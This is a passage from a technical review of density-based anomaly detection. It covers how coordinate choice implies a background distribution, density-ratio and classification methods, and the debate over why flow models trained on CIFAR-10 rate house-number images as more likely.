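The two sides disagree less than Abu Zaid's rejection suggests. He accepts all of the mathematics and agrees that low density means nothing without an argument for the chosen representation. He also wants the definition of the problem to be invariant, so that whether an object is an anomaly doesn't depend on how we write it down. But he rejects the same demand on methods that have only normal data to learn from. Le Lan and Dinh don't propose an invariant method that learns only from normal data. They recommend adding prior knowledge openly, and the alternative they discuss at most length compares two distributions.

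Tan traces much of the dispute to the meaning of "anomaly". If we define anomalies as points of low density in the original coordinates, a perfect density model catches every one by definition. If we instead think each object simply is or isn't an anomaly, we have a classification problem with the labels missing. Tan finds the principle more reasonable on that second view, though still a very strong assumption. He adds that another coordinate system might separate normal data from anomalies better. An invertible map can't reduce the overlap between the two distributions, because it moves both together, but it can make the difference detectable with a density threshold. Changing the scale alone raised the detection rate for the drifted sensor from 26% to 91%.

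Abu Zaid points out that methods that violate the principle often work, and he makes practitioners responsible for matching the representation to the method. He thinks this makes the choice of features even more important in anomaly detection than in the rest of machine learning. Le Lan and Dinh are less willing to trust current practice than he is, because people routinely apply density scoring to whatever pixels the camera and file format supply, without asking whether those coordinates suit the task.

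## Does comparing the density with a second distribution solve the problem?

A detector that learns only the nominal distribution can do better than guessing only if its verdicts depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. One way to avoid this dependence is to compare an observation's density under the nominal distribution with its density under a second one, called the background distribution, which represents anomalies or data in general. (Particle physicists use "background" for the normal data, which is nearly the opposite.) The comparison gives the same verdict in every coordinate system, but someone has to choose the background distribution.

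### Every density is already a ratio

A density is a ratio of probability to volume, $p = dP/d\mu$, where $\mu$ is the base measure. Le Lan and Dinh trace the whole problem to the denominator, which changes with the coordinates.

So we can try a denominator that moves with the data. Let the background distribution have density $q$, and score each point by the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, with low values counting as anomalous. An invertible map $f$ divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels:

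$$\frac{p_Z(f(x))}{q_Z(f(x))} = \frac{p(x)\,/\,|\det J_f(x)|}{q(x)\,/\,|\det J_f(x)|} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For the dust on the disc, $p(x) = 2x$. If anomalous specks are equally likely to lie at any distance from the centre, then $q(x) = 1$ and the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is $2x$. Changing to the fourth-power coordinate divides both densities by $4x^3$, giving $1/(2x^2)$ and $1/(4x^3)$. The shared factor cancels, so their ratio is still $2x$. This cancellation is also why the weakly supervised classifier in the collider experiments was so stable.

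### Choosing coordinates means choosing a background

Density scoring looks like a method without a background, but it has one. Suppose that a map $f$ sends the data into a space of finite volume $V$, and imagine anomalies spread evenly over that space. In the original coordinates, these anomalies are dense wherever $f$ stretches space and sparse wherever $f$ squeezes it:

$$q_f(x) = \frac{|\det J_f(x)|}{V}.$$

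Now the density of normal data in the new coordinates is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|} = \frac{1}{V}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q_f(x)}.$$

Because the constant $V$ does not affect the ranking, density scoring in the new coordinates flags exactly the same points as ratio scoring against $q_f$ at any false alarm rate. For $z = x^4$, the implied background is $4x^3$, and $2x/(4x^3)$ is the density $1/(2x^2)$ we found before.

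| Coordinate | Implied background | Anomalies expected within 0.5 of the centre | Anomalies expected beyond 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $1$ | 50% | 10% |
| $x^2$ | $2x$ | 25% | 19% |
| $x^4$ | $4x^3$ | 6% | 34% |

In normal dust, 25% of the specks lie within 0.5 of the centre and 19% lie beyond 0.9. An engineer who records $x^2$ therefore implicitly expects anomalies to be distributed like normal dust, which is why density scoring in that coordinate could not tell the two apart.

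Conversely, any suitable background $q$ corresponds to a change of coordinates. If we build the Knothe–Rosenblatt map from $q$ instead of from $p$, its Jacobian determinant is $q$, so the density of normal data in the new coordinates is $p/q$. Choosing coordinates for density scoring is therefore the same as choosing a background, although people who choose coordinates seldom realise that they are guessing where anomalies will be.

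If the new space has infinite volume, no probability distribution can spread evenly over it. The ratio still gives a ranking, though, and in practice we can cut off the range. For example, the second engineer recorded $e^{-x}$ instead of the sensor reading $x$, which implies a background proportional to $e^{-x}$. If we consider only readings between −5 and 5, this background puts 99% of the anomalies below zero, which helps explain why the detector missed most readings from a sensor that had drifted upwards. The third engineer's scale, $e^{x}$, implies that anomalies are mostly high readings, which suited that fault much better.

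The jet masses follow the same pattern. Taking their logarithms multiplies the density by $m_1 m_2$, which is the same as dividing it by a background density proportional to $1/(m_1 m_2)$. Using that background amounts to guessing that anomalies have light jets. The hypothetical particle produced heavy jets, which may explain part of the normalizing flow's lower score with log-masses.

### When a ratio is the best possible score

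Modelling the unknown explicitly is about as old as using neural networks for fault monitoring. In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth (1993) combined a density model with a classifier for known faults, using Bayes' rule and prior estimates of how often data would come from known and unknown sources. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Bishop's threshold on the density also began as a comparison with a background distribution, which he took to be uniform by default.

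Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of all observations are anomalies with density $q$, and the rest are normal. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular observation is an anomaly:

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}.$$

The probability that a reading is anomalous depends on the reading only through the ratio $p/q$. If 1% of readings come from sensors that have drifted to a mean of 3, a reading of 2 has a 4% chance of being one of them, a reading of 3 has a 48% chance and a reading of 4 has a 95% chance. A reading of −3 has only about a one in 70 million chance of being one of them, although density scoring would flag it. If the background is instead spread evenly between −10 and 10, readings of 3 and −3 both have a 10% chance of being anomalous. The normal data are the same in both calculations,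 so only the background accounts for the difference.

If the background is right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other score does better. Flagging the points where $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds some cutoff $c$ catches at least as many anomalies as any other detector with the same false alarm rate. Any other region with that false alarm rate must leave out some of the flagged points and add others with the same total normal probability. For each unit of normal probability, the points left out contain more than $c$ units of anomaly probability and the points added contain at most $c$, so the exchange can only lose anomalies.

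For the upward drift, $q(x)/p(x) = e^{3x - 4.5}$, which rises with $x$. So the best detector with 5% false alarms flags readings above 1.645, and it detects 91% of drifted readings.

In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) apply the lemma to density scoring. Flagging points where $p$ is low is the same as flagging points where $1/p$ is high, so this method is optimal when $q$ is constant. They point out that it can perform arbitrarily badly when anomalies are far from uniform and overlap with normal data, as the jammed sensor's readings do.

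### Turning the problem into classification

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) define anomalies relative to a known reference distribution $\mu$. If $h$ is the density of normal data relative to $\mu$, a point $x$ is anomalous when $h(x) \le \rho$ for a chosen threshold $\rho$. They stress that $\mu$ and $\rho$ together describe the anomalies. With algorithms that implicitly make $\mu$ uniform, such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, the user can choose only $\rho$.

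With $\mu$ in the open, an ordinary classifier can do the work. Label the normal data 1, draw artificial points from $\mu$ and label them −1, and let normal data make up a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ of the total. Then

$$P(\text{label } 1 \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s},$$

which is above one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. For the dust with a background even in distance and $\rho = 0.5$, we would use two real specks for every artificial one. A perfect classifier would flag specks within 0.25 of the centre. The same procedure with artificial specks drawn from $4x^3$ would, with a suitable $\rho$, flag specks near the edge.

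The classifier's error rate on held-out data is a practical measure of how well it has found the region, which is otherwise hard to check. But the error rate only measures how well the classifier separates normal data from the artificial points, so it is a poor guide to how well it detects real faults unless they resemble those points.

A wrong guess about the distribution of anomalies may matter little in simple cases. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott describe the reference measure as a prior on that distribution. They tested a uniform prior on five small datasets with between 2 and 20 measurements each, and in some cases it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on real anomalies. They conclude that the uniform assumption is often quite robust. They also call it "noninformative", which is harder to accept, because a distribution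 uniform in watts is far from uniform in decibels.

Uniform sampling also works poorly in many dimensions, because almost all the artificial points land too far from the normal data to help a classifier learn the boundary. Davenport and colleagues avoided this by drawing points from small spheres around the normal examples, then removing some so that the rest were more evenly spaced.

Scott and Blanchard avoid guessing by learning the background from data. Like the weakly supervised collider classifier, their method compares a clean sample with an unlabelled one, in which some fraction $\pi$ of the observations are anomalies. If the unlabelled sample has density $m(x) = (1-\pi)p(x) + \pi q(x)$, then

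$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side increases with $q/p$. A perfect classifier trained to distinguish the clean sample from the unlabelled one therefore ranks points in the optimal order, even when $\pi$ and $q$ are unknown.

This comparison works even for the jammed sensor. Suppose 1% of the unlabelled readings come from jammed sensors and are spread evenly within 0.05 of zero. Readings in that band are 1.24 times as dense in the unlabelled sample as in the clean one, while readings elsewhere are 0.99 times as dense. The band contains 4% of normal readings, so a detector allowed 5% false alarms can flag the whole band and catch every jammed reading.

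The method needs anomalies in the unlabelled sample, and it becomes harder as they get rarer. Scott and Blanchard's error bound divides any shortfall on the artificial task by $\pi$, the proportion of anomalies in that sample. If one point in a thousand is an anomaly, failing to flag just 0.01% of the sample, made up of points the best classifier would have flagged, could mean missing an extra 10% of the anomalies. As a precaution against a sample with no anomalies, Scott and Blanchard suggest adding a few uniform points to it, so that the method falls back on density scoring. An engineer who wants to detect a fault that has never occurred is then relying on the uniform background again.

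### Noise, general photographs and file compressors

For images and other complex data, researchers have mostly built a background distribution without examples of anomalies. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria absent from a classifier's training data. They trained a density model on 250-letter sequences from ten known classes and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, because its scores depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new.

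Their remedy assumes that each input combines two independent parts, general statistics $x_B$ and meaningful patterns $x_S$, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They made a noisy copy of the training data by replacing letters at random, typically 10–20%, and trained a second model on it. If the noise destroys the patterns but leaves the general statistics intact, both models assign $x_B$ the same probability, which cancels in the ratio of their densities and leaves only the part that depends on $x_S$. The AUROC rose to 0.76 for bacteria, and from 0.10 to 0.93 for a model trained on images of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers.

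Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. These differed from the test anomalies but still provided some information about what the test anomalies might be like. Ren and colleagues note that simulated anomalies can be used instead.

Using a noise background also means guessing that anomalies look like damaged normal data. For the single sensor, adding standard normal noise to the readings gives a wider bell curve, and the ratio is proportional to $e^{-x^2/4}$. The ratio ranks readings exactly as the original density does, so it still misses the jammed sensor.

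Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, used general photographs as the background. They trained one model on 80 Million Tiny Images, then trained a copy of it further on the normal images alone. This choice of background assumes that an anomaly is an ordinary picture of something else. The general collection can safely contain normal images too, for the same reason that Scott and Blanchard could use a contaminated sample.

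Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used a lossless file compressor. They had found that density models give simple images high densities and complex ones low densities, with correlations stronger than −0.9 between density and compressed size for models of animals and vehicles. A compressor that shrinks an image to $L(x)$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, since short files correspond to images it treats as common. Their score is

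$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

the number of extra bits that the trained model needs compared with the compressor. A plain grey square has a high density, but the compressor describes it in even fewer bits, so $S$ is high and the square counts as an anomaly.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The harder test uses a related collection, CIFAR-100, with 100 other kinds of object.

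| Background | House numbers, density alone | House numbers, ratio | Other objects, density alone | Other objects, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies (Ren and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.93 | | |
| General photographs (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| PNG compressor (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| FLIF compressor (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

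The result in the last row is probably too favourable. Schirrmeister and colleagues object that Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with the same normal images they had used for training. When Serrà and colleagues tested new normal images as if they were anomalies, the AUROC was 0.62, whereas a good detector would score about 0.5 because both sets are normal. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from separating images used in training from images that were not.

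These backgrounds make it possible to detect house numbers as anomalies, but they are much less useful for telling one collection of objects from another. They can also make detection worse. When house numbers were the normal data and animals and vehicles were the anomalies, density alone scored 0.98, and comparing it with PNG reduced the score to 0.74.

The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of background data. The AUROC on house numbers was 0.94 when one Glow, a type of flow, modeled the normal images and another modeled the background. Replacing the second Glow with a PixelCNN trained on the same general photographs reduced it to 0.17. The type of network would not matter if both models were perfect density models. The method seems to work partly because two similar networks make similar errors, which cancel.

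Another result from Ren and colleagues suggests that the exact ratio isn't the whole explanation. They trained a classifier to tell normal images of clothing from noisy copies. In theory, its output measures the same ratio as their two density models, but it scored 0.46 at detecting handwritten digits, while the density models scored 0.97.

A density ratio is the same in all coordinates for a fixed pair of distributions, but methods based on noise or compression construct the background from the data's numerical values, so changing coordinates can change the background. For example, adding equal noise to jet masses and to their logarithms produces two different backgrounds. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order loses no information, but it would make the PNG files much larger because PNG compression relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. To keep the ratio unchanged,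 one has to build the background once and then transform it to the new coordinates.

### What recent work makes of ratios

Li and colleagues agree that the ratio is the right target, and they show how far the nominal density can be from it. Suppose normal readings follow the standard normal distribution and anomalies follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect density model of the normal readings then has an AUROC of about 0.86. A bell curve centred on a huge negative number describes normal data terribly, but it ranks readings from low to high, as the true ratio does, so its AUROC is about 0.92, the highest any detector can achieve here.

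Li and colleagues also tested a classifier with an extra class for "anything else", which is another way to learn a background. They trained it with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as example anomalies. It recognised bottles and cans as anomalies but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that the approach works only if the example anomalies are similar to those the classifier will encounter in use, and that this is often unrealistic to expect, for instance in autonomous driving.

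Other recent methods return to choosing coordinates. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based OOD Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) runs images through a network that has already learned useful features, then uses a diffusion model to estimate the density of normal data in that feature space. Without an explicit background, it reports high densities for normal images and low ones for anomalies. By the equivalence above, this method implicitly compares normal data with a uniform distribution over the feature space. That may well be a better guess about unfamiliar photographs than a uniform distribution over pixels. SITN, the 2026 method that checks noise vectors, also has no explicit background and did about as well on house numbers as the best ratios.

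### Is there a background that everyone should use?

Statisticians have a nearly standard denominator for unknown parameters, the Jeffreys measure. Dividing by it makes highest-density regions the same in every coordinate system. *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators* (Druilhet and Marin, 2007) gives the example of a coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads. All values of $\theta$ are equally plausible before the first toss, which lands heads. Without the Jeffreys denominator, the density of $\theta$ is now highest at 1. The density of the log-odds is highest at a point that corresponds to $\theta = 2/3$, and the density of the odds at one that corresponds to $\theta = 1/3$, which would mean that the coin favours tails even though its only toss came up heads.

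Druilhet and Marin divide by the Jeffreys measure instead of ordinary volume. Its density is $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, where $I$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change with $\theta$. For the coin, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, and the ratio is proportional to $\theta^{3/2}(1-\theta)^{1/2}$, which peaks at 3/4. A change of scale divides $\sqrt{I}$ by the same factor as the density, so the peak corresponds to $\theta = 3/4$ on all three scales. They acknowledge that the Jeffreys measure doesn't exist in many important problems where the usual smoothness conditions fail.

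For anomaly detection, the more basic obstacle is that sensor readings come with no parametric family, a set of distributions indexed by $\theta$. We could supply one by assuming that the readings of every sensor, working or faulty, follow some bell curve, and then average these curves, weighted by the Jeffreys measure. The resulting background depends on the family we choose. If the standard deviation is always 1 and only the mean varies, every mean gets equal weight and the background is uniform, so comparing the density with it ranks readings exactly as the density alone does.

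If the mean is instead always 0 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ varies, with weights proportional to $1/\sigma$, the background is proportional to $1/|x|$. With 5% false alarms, the ratio flags readings within about 0.056 of zero or more than 2.8 away from it. This detector catches the jammed sensor every time and the drifted one 58% of the time, which none of the earlier detectors did. But a sample of normal readings, all drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives no reason to prefer one family to the other.

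Le Lan and Dinh suggest choosing the denominator to suit a purpose. In reinforcement learning, for example, researchers have encouraged agents to explore by estimating how much the agents would learn from a situation. This quantity need not depend on coordinates.

Per Martin-Löf, Leonid Levin and others developed a much more ambitious candidate for the second distribution in algorithmic information theory, from the 1960s onwards. If a general-purpose computer runs random bits as its program, $m(x)$ is the probability that it prints $x$ and stops. Data with a short description get a high $m(x)$, because the computer is more likely to receive a short program by chance. The universal test flags $x$ when $m(x)/P(x)$ is large, where $P(x)$ is the nominal probability.

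Its false alarm rate is easy to control. The average of $m(x)/P(x)$ over normal data is the sum of $m(x)$ over all possible outcomes, which is at most 1. So at most 5% of normal data can have a ratio of 20 or more.

Its power comes from including every background that a computer can sample from. If a program of $k$ bits generates data from a background $Q$, then the random bits begin with that program with probability $2^{-k}$, and therefore

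$$m(x) \ge 2^{-k}\, Q(x).$$

The universal test's log-ratio is at most $k$ bits worse than the log-ratio for any background an engineer might have thought of. Consider a million flips of the coin that shows ones 75% of the time. An ordinary sequence has a probability of about $2^{-811{,}000}$ and no description much shorter than 811,000 bits. A sequence of 750,000 ones followed by 250,000 zeros has about the same probability, but a very short program can print it, so the test flags it without anyone having to decide beforehand whether the order of the flips matters. The test also flags a million ones.

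The extra $k$ bits are negligible for a million coin flips, but they may not be for a single picture. A small colour image takes 24,576 bits to store without compression. If a program that generates realistic photographs of house numbers needs more bits than that, the inequality guarantees no more for a single image than a uniform background over pixel values would. The value of $m(x)$ also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to change whether a single input counts as an anomaly. For any given photograph, someone could design a language in which a very short program produces it.

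No algorithm can compute $m(x)$. A computer can keep running programs and raise its estimate as they finish, but we can never be sure that it has found all the short ones. It can therefore show that an input is anomalous by finding a short description, but it can't in general show that an input is normal. Serrà and colleagues describe their compressor as a practical substitute, because the size of a compressed file is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. But real compressors exploit only the kinds of regularity they were designed to exploit. PNG uses smooth areas and repeated patterns, not what a photograph shows, which may be why it helped so little in telling ten kinds of animals and vehicles from a hundred kinds of other things.

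## Are the known failures the fault of the models rather than the definition?

Much of the work on density ratios, including the noisy copies and the file compressors, began as an attempt to fix one failure, in which density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. The models may have estimated the density of ordinary photographs badly, or low density in pixel coordinates may be a poor definition of an anomaly.

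### Animals and house numbers

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They computed the model's densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They repeated the test with a model trained on pictures of clothing, using handwritten digits in place of house numbers.

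Their unit was bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean higher densities.

| Model trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers, new images | 2.057 |
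| Clothing | Clothing, new images | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Digits | 1.833 |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, or about 3,300 bits in total. The model therefore assigned a typical image of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new image from CIFAR-10, the collection it was trained on.

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to house numbers in general, so a few odd images did not cause the failure. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder did the same, averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. But a Glow trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the failure occurred in only one direction.

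Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that pixel values in SVHN, the house numbers, have similar averages to those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they greyed the images, moving every pixel value towards the middle of its range, the densities rose. Images of a single colour scored even better than house numbers, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to network designs that favour correlations between nearby pixels over what a picture shows.

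The jammed sensor's readings also sit inside the normal range, and we know the exact density in that case, so the failure comes from the definition. Nobody knows the exact density of photographs, and Nalisnick and colleagues said that they could not conclude that the models were at fault.

### The case against the models

Zhang and colleagues, who also argued against typical sets, attribute the failures to the models. They would not expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. If that is right, the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions have disjoint supports, meaning they share no images, and the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number. A perfect density model would then detect every house number. The density would stay zero under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, so no such change could prevent this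 detection.

One objection is that models trained on CIFAR-10 never seem to generate house numbers, which suggests that the models have learned to give such images low probability. Zhang and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose there are 1,000,000 normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 anomalous images that never occur. A perfect model gives each normal image a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each anomaly a probability of zero.

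Now suppose that a trained model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the anomalies and spreads it evenly among them. The new probabilities are

$$\text{normal: } \frac{0.99}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.99 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad \text{anomalous: } \frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

Every anomaly is now slightly more probable than every normal image, so the AUROC is zero. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are normal, and its average $-\log p$ on normal images has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With just 100 anomalous images, moving 0.01% of the probability would also reduce the AUROC to zero, and the average would rise only to 13.8156. Because training works by lowering this average, it provides only a weak signal for correcting such a mistake.

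The actual error could be far smaller. The CIFAR-10 model needed 0.332 more bits per dimension to encode house numbers than the model trained on them, or about 1,020 more bits per image. If we treat the house-number model as perfect, the CIFAR-10 model could produce these figures while giving house numbers a total probability of only $2^{-1020}$, so small that it would practically never generate one.

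Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, with an added penalty for giving high densities to particular anomalies. The penalty required examples of those anomalies, but it removed the reversal without making the model fit normal images any worse. Two models can therefore fit normal data equally well and give completely different densities to the anomalies, so a good fit is no evidence that a model's density for house numbers is right.

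The numerical example answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the models are wrong. A true distribution can also have high-density regions that almost never produce a sample, such as the centre of a bell curve in 100 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had reasoned similarly about true distributions. Their case therefore depends on the assumption of disjoint supports, which they call untestable.

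They support this assumption by pointing out that if the supports overlapped, no detector could separate the two collections perfectly. This is true, but the unavoidable error might be tiny. The 100 working sensors could all read close to zero, as jammed sensors do, but this is so improbable that a detector could treat such readings as a fault and almost never be wrong.

### What slight noise changes

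Le Lan and Dinh accept that one can assume CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, but reply that adding slight Gaussian noise would remove the zero densities. They also advise scepticism about the intuition that the supports are disjoint, because intuitions about density in many dimensions have already proved unreliable.

The noise gives the data a positive density, as their propositions require, but it does not explain the reversal. Suppose that normal readings fall evenly between 0 and 1 and anomalies fall between 2 and 3. The density of normal readings at 2 is zero. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it to about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, while the density in the middle of the normal range is still about 1, so density scoring catches the anomalies as easily as before.

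Some change of coordinates could now hide the anomalies, but it would have to squeeze the space around 2 by a factor of more than $10^{23}$ relative to the middle of the normal range. Nobody would choose such a scale for a single sensor. In an image with 3,072 values, however, the factors for each value multiply. The 3,300-bit gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found corresponds to a factor of only about 2.1 per value, so fairly modest differences in how a map stretches different images can have a large effect.

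Zhang and colleagues' argument requires the true density at images of house numbers to be zero, or at least very low in pixel coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh need only a positive density to show that no guarantee holds in every coordinate system. To blame the definition for this particular failure, though, one would have to show that the true density in pixel coordinates is higher at images of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh offer their argument as a potentially simpler explanation of such failures, but they don't measure the true density.

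### Better models that detect worse

If estimation error were the only problem, we would expect a more accurate model to be a better detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the truth, so that they would know the true density. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on them for only 50 passes through the data. On new images from the first model, the first model averaged 3.45 bits per dimension and the second averaged 3.67, a difference of nearly 700 bits per image.

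The anomalies were photographs of celebrities. The true model had an AUROC of 0.96, and the partly trained one had 0.98. The partly trained model's errors had lowered the density of the faces more than that of the normal images. The improvement is small, and Zhang and colleagues present it as an awkward consequence of letting supports overlap, but removing all estimation error in this case would make detection worse.

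The same set-up suggests a case where even the exact density would fail badly. Images from their Glow average 3.45 bits per dimension, while the similar Glow in the 2018 experiment gave house numbers an average of 2.389. If we treated such a model as the true distribution and house numbers as anomalies, the exact density would almost certainly rate the anomalies as more normal than the model's own images. Model error could not explain this failure, because the model would be the true distribution, though Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that real photographs do not come from Glow.

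In an example from Li and colleagues, normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2. The example shows why a more accurate density model does not always detect anomalies better. The table compares the exact density with models that have the right shape but the wrong centre.

| Centre of the model | Mismatch with normal data (KL divergence, nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
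| −1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.14 |

The models centred on −1 and 1 fit normal data equally badly, but the first detects anomalies better than the exact density does, while the second is no better than guessing. The difference comes from the direction of the error relative to the anomalies, and normal data contain no information about that.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They ran ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through a network called ResNet-50 and modelled the resulting features with one bell curve per class. They started with curves that had the spread and correlations of the actual features, then changed them step by step until they were equally wide in every direction. With each step, the fit to normal data got worse and detection of photographs from other classes improved.

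RealNVP flows of several sizes were also trained on celebrity faces and tested with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. The worst-fitting models detected anomalies poorly, but AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved. A much newer model, the Diffusion Transformer, failed badly on close-up photographs of textures but did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. Its anomaly score was its error in predicting noise added to an image, which is related to a lower bound on the log-density. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had not been trained on those photographs.

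None of these models is perfect, so the results do not settle which explanation is right for photographs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can improve its average fit while its errors outside the support stay the same or grow. If the definition is at fault, there is no reason to expect a better fit to improve detection. Either way, a developer cannot choose the best detector by choosing the model that fits normal data best.

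### Tables of measurements

If ordinary coordinates often spoiled density scoring, density scoring should also fail on ordinary data tables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on all 47 tables in the ADBench benchmark. They trained it on half of each table's normal rows, then tested it on the other half and the anomalies.

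Density scoring had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods compared, at 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. Density scoring did worse than guessing on only one table, about yeast, where its AUROC was 0.465 and eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5. No other method beat it by more than 0.17 on any table. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same tables, so the anomalies influenced the tuning of all 14.

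This is good evidence that density scoring is useful in practice. People chose the columns and units of these tables for many different reasons, and low density still picked out most of the anomalies.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to the tables having fewer dimensions and columns that are less strongly related to one another. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their dimensions, while the corresponding share was 70% for one of the tables and 39–81% for three others.

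Both differences should make densities easier to estimate, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation. But the tables also contain different kinds of anomalies, which may suit density scoring better than house numbers do.

### Densities of learned features

Järve and colleagues kept the animals and the house numbers but changed the coordinates. They used a diffusion model to estimate densities on the internal features of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, instead of on pixels. The reversal disappeared, and the AUROC for house numbers was 0.93, whereas for pixels it is usually below 0.1.

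This experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement is not clear evidence that coordinates are to blame. The classifier discards much of the image, so its features are not equivalent to the pixels. It also learned from labels, which the pixel models never had. It produces far fewer numbers per image, so their density should be easier to estimate. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better coordinates and how much from better estimates.

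The same method was less successful on ImageNet-200, an image collection with 200 classes. Its AUROC was 0.52 for anomalies similar to the normal images and 0.64 for more distant ones, while a single bell curve scored 0.71 and 0.77. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned.

They also conclude from their CIFAR results that better density estimators detect anomalies better. The diffusion model did beat three simpler estimators, but on CIFAR-10 the single bell curve beat both a mixture of bell curves and a kernel estimate, which places a small bump at each training example. These two methods can describe more complicated shapes than a single bell curve can, so the pattern is less clear than the conclusion suggests.

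### Entropy and the size of the mismatch

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, attribute the reversal to entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for a distribution. Photographs of animals and vehicles have more varied detail than those of house numbers, so their entropy is higher and each photograph tends to have a lower density.

To test this, they added faint noise to the house numbers only and measured their densities with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. The pictures still showed house numbers, so the density must have depended much more on fine texture than on content.

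A real detector can't add noise only to the anomalies, because they haven't been identified yet. Kim and Yoon instead use a separate, pretrained network to measure how similar each image is to the training images, and add more noise to the less similar ones. With another flow, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.03 to 0.99. But the AUROC was also 0.99 when they gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image. The similarity measure alone scored slightly higher, so it accounts for the improvement on this pair.

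Their theoretical argument is more useful for deciding what went wrong. Let $P$ be the normal distribution of images, $Q$ the anomalies and $m$ the model's density. An identity from earlier work gives the difference between the average log-densities of normal and anomalous images:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log m] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

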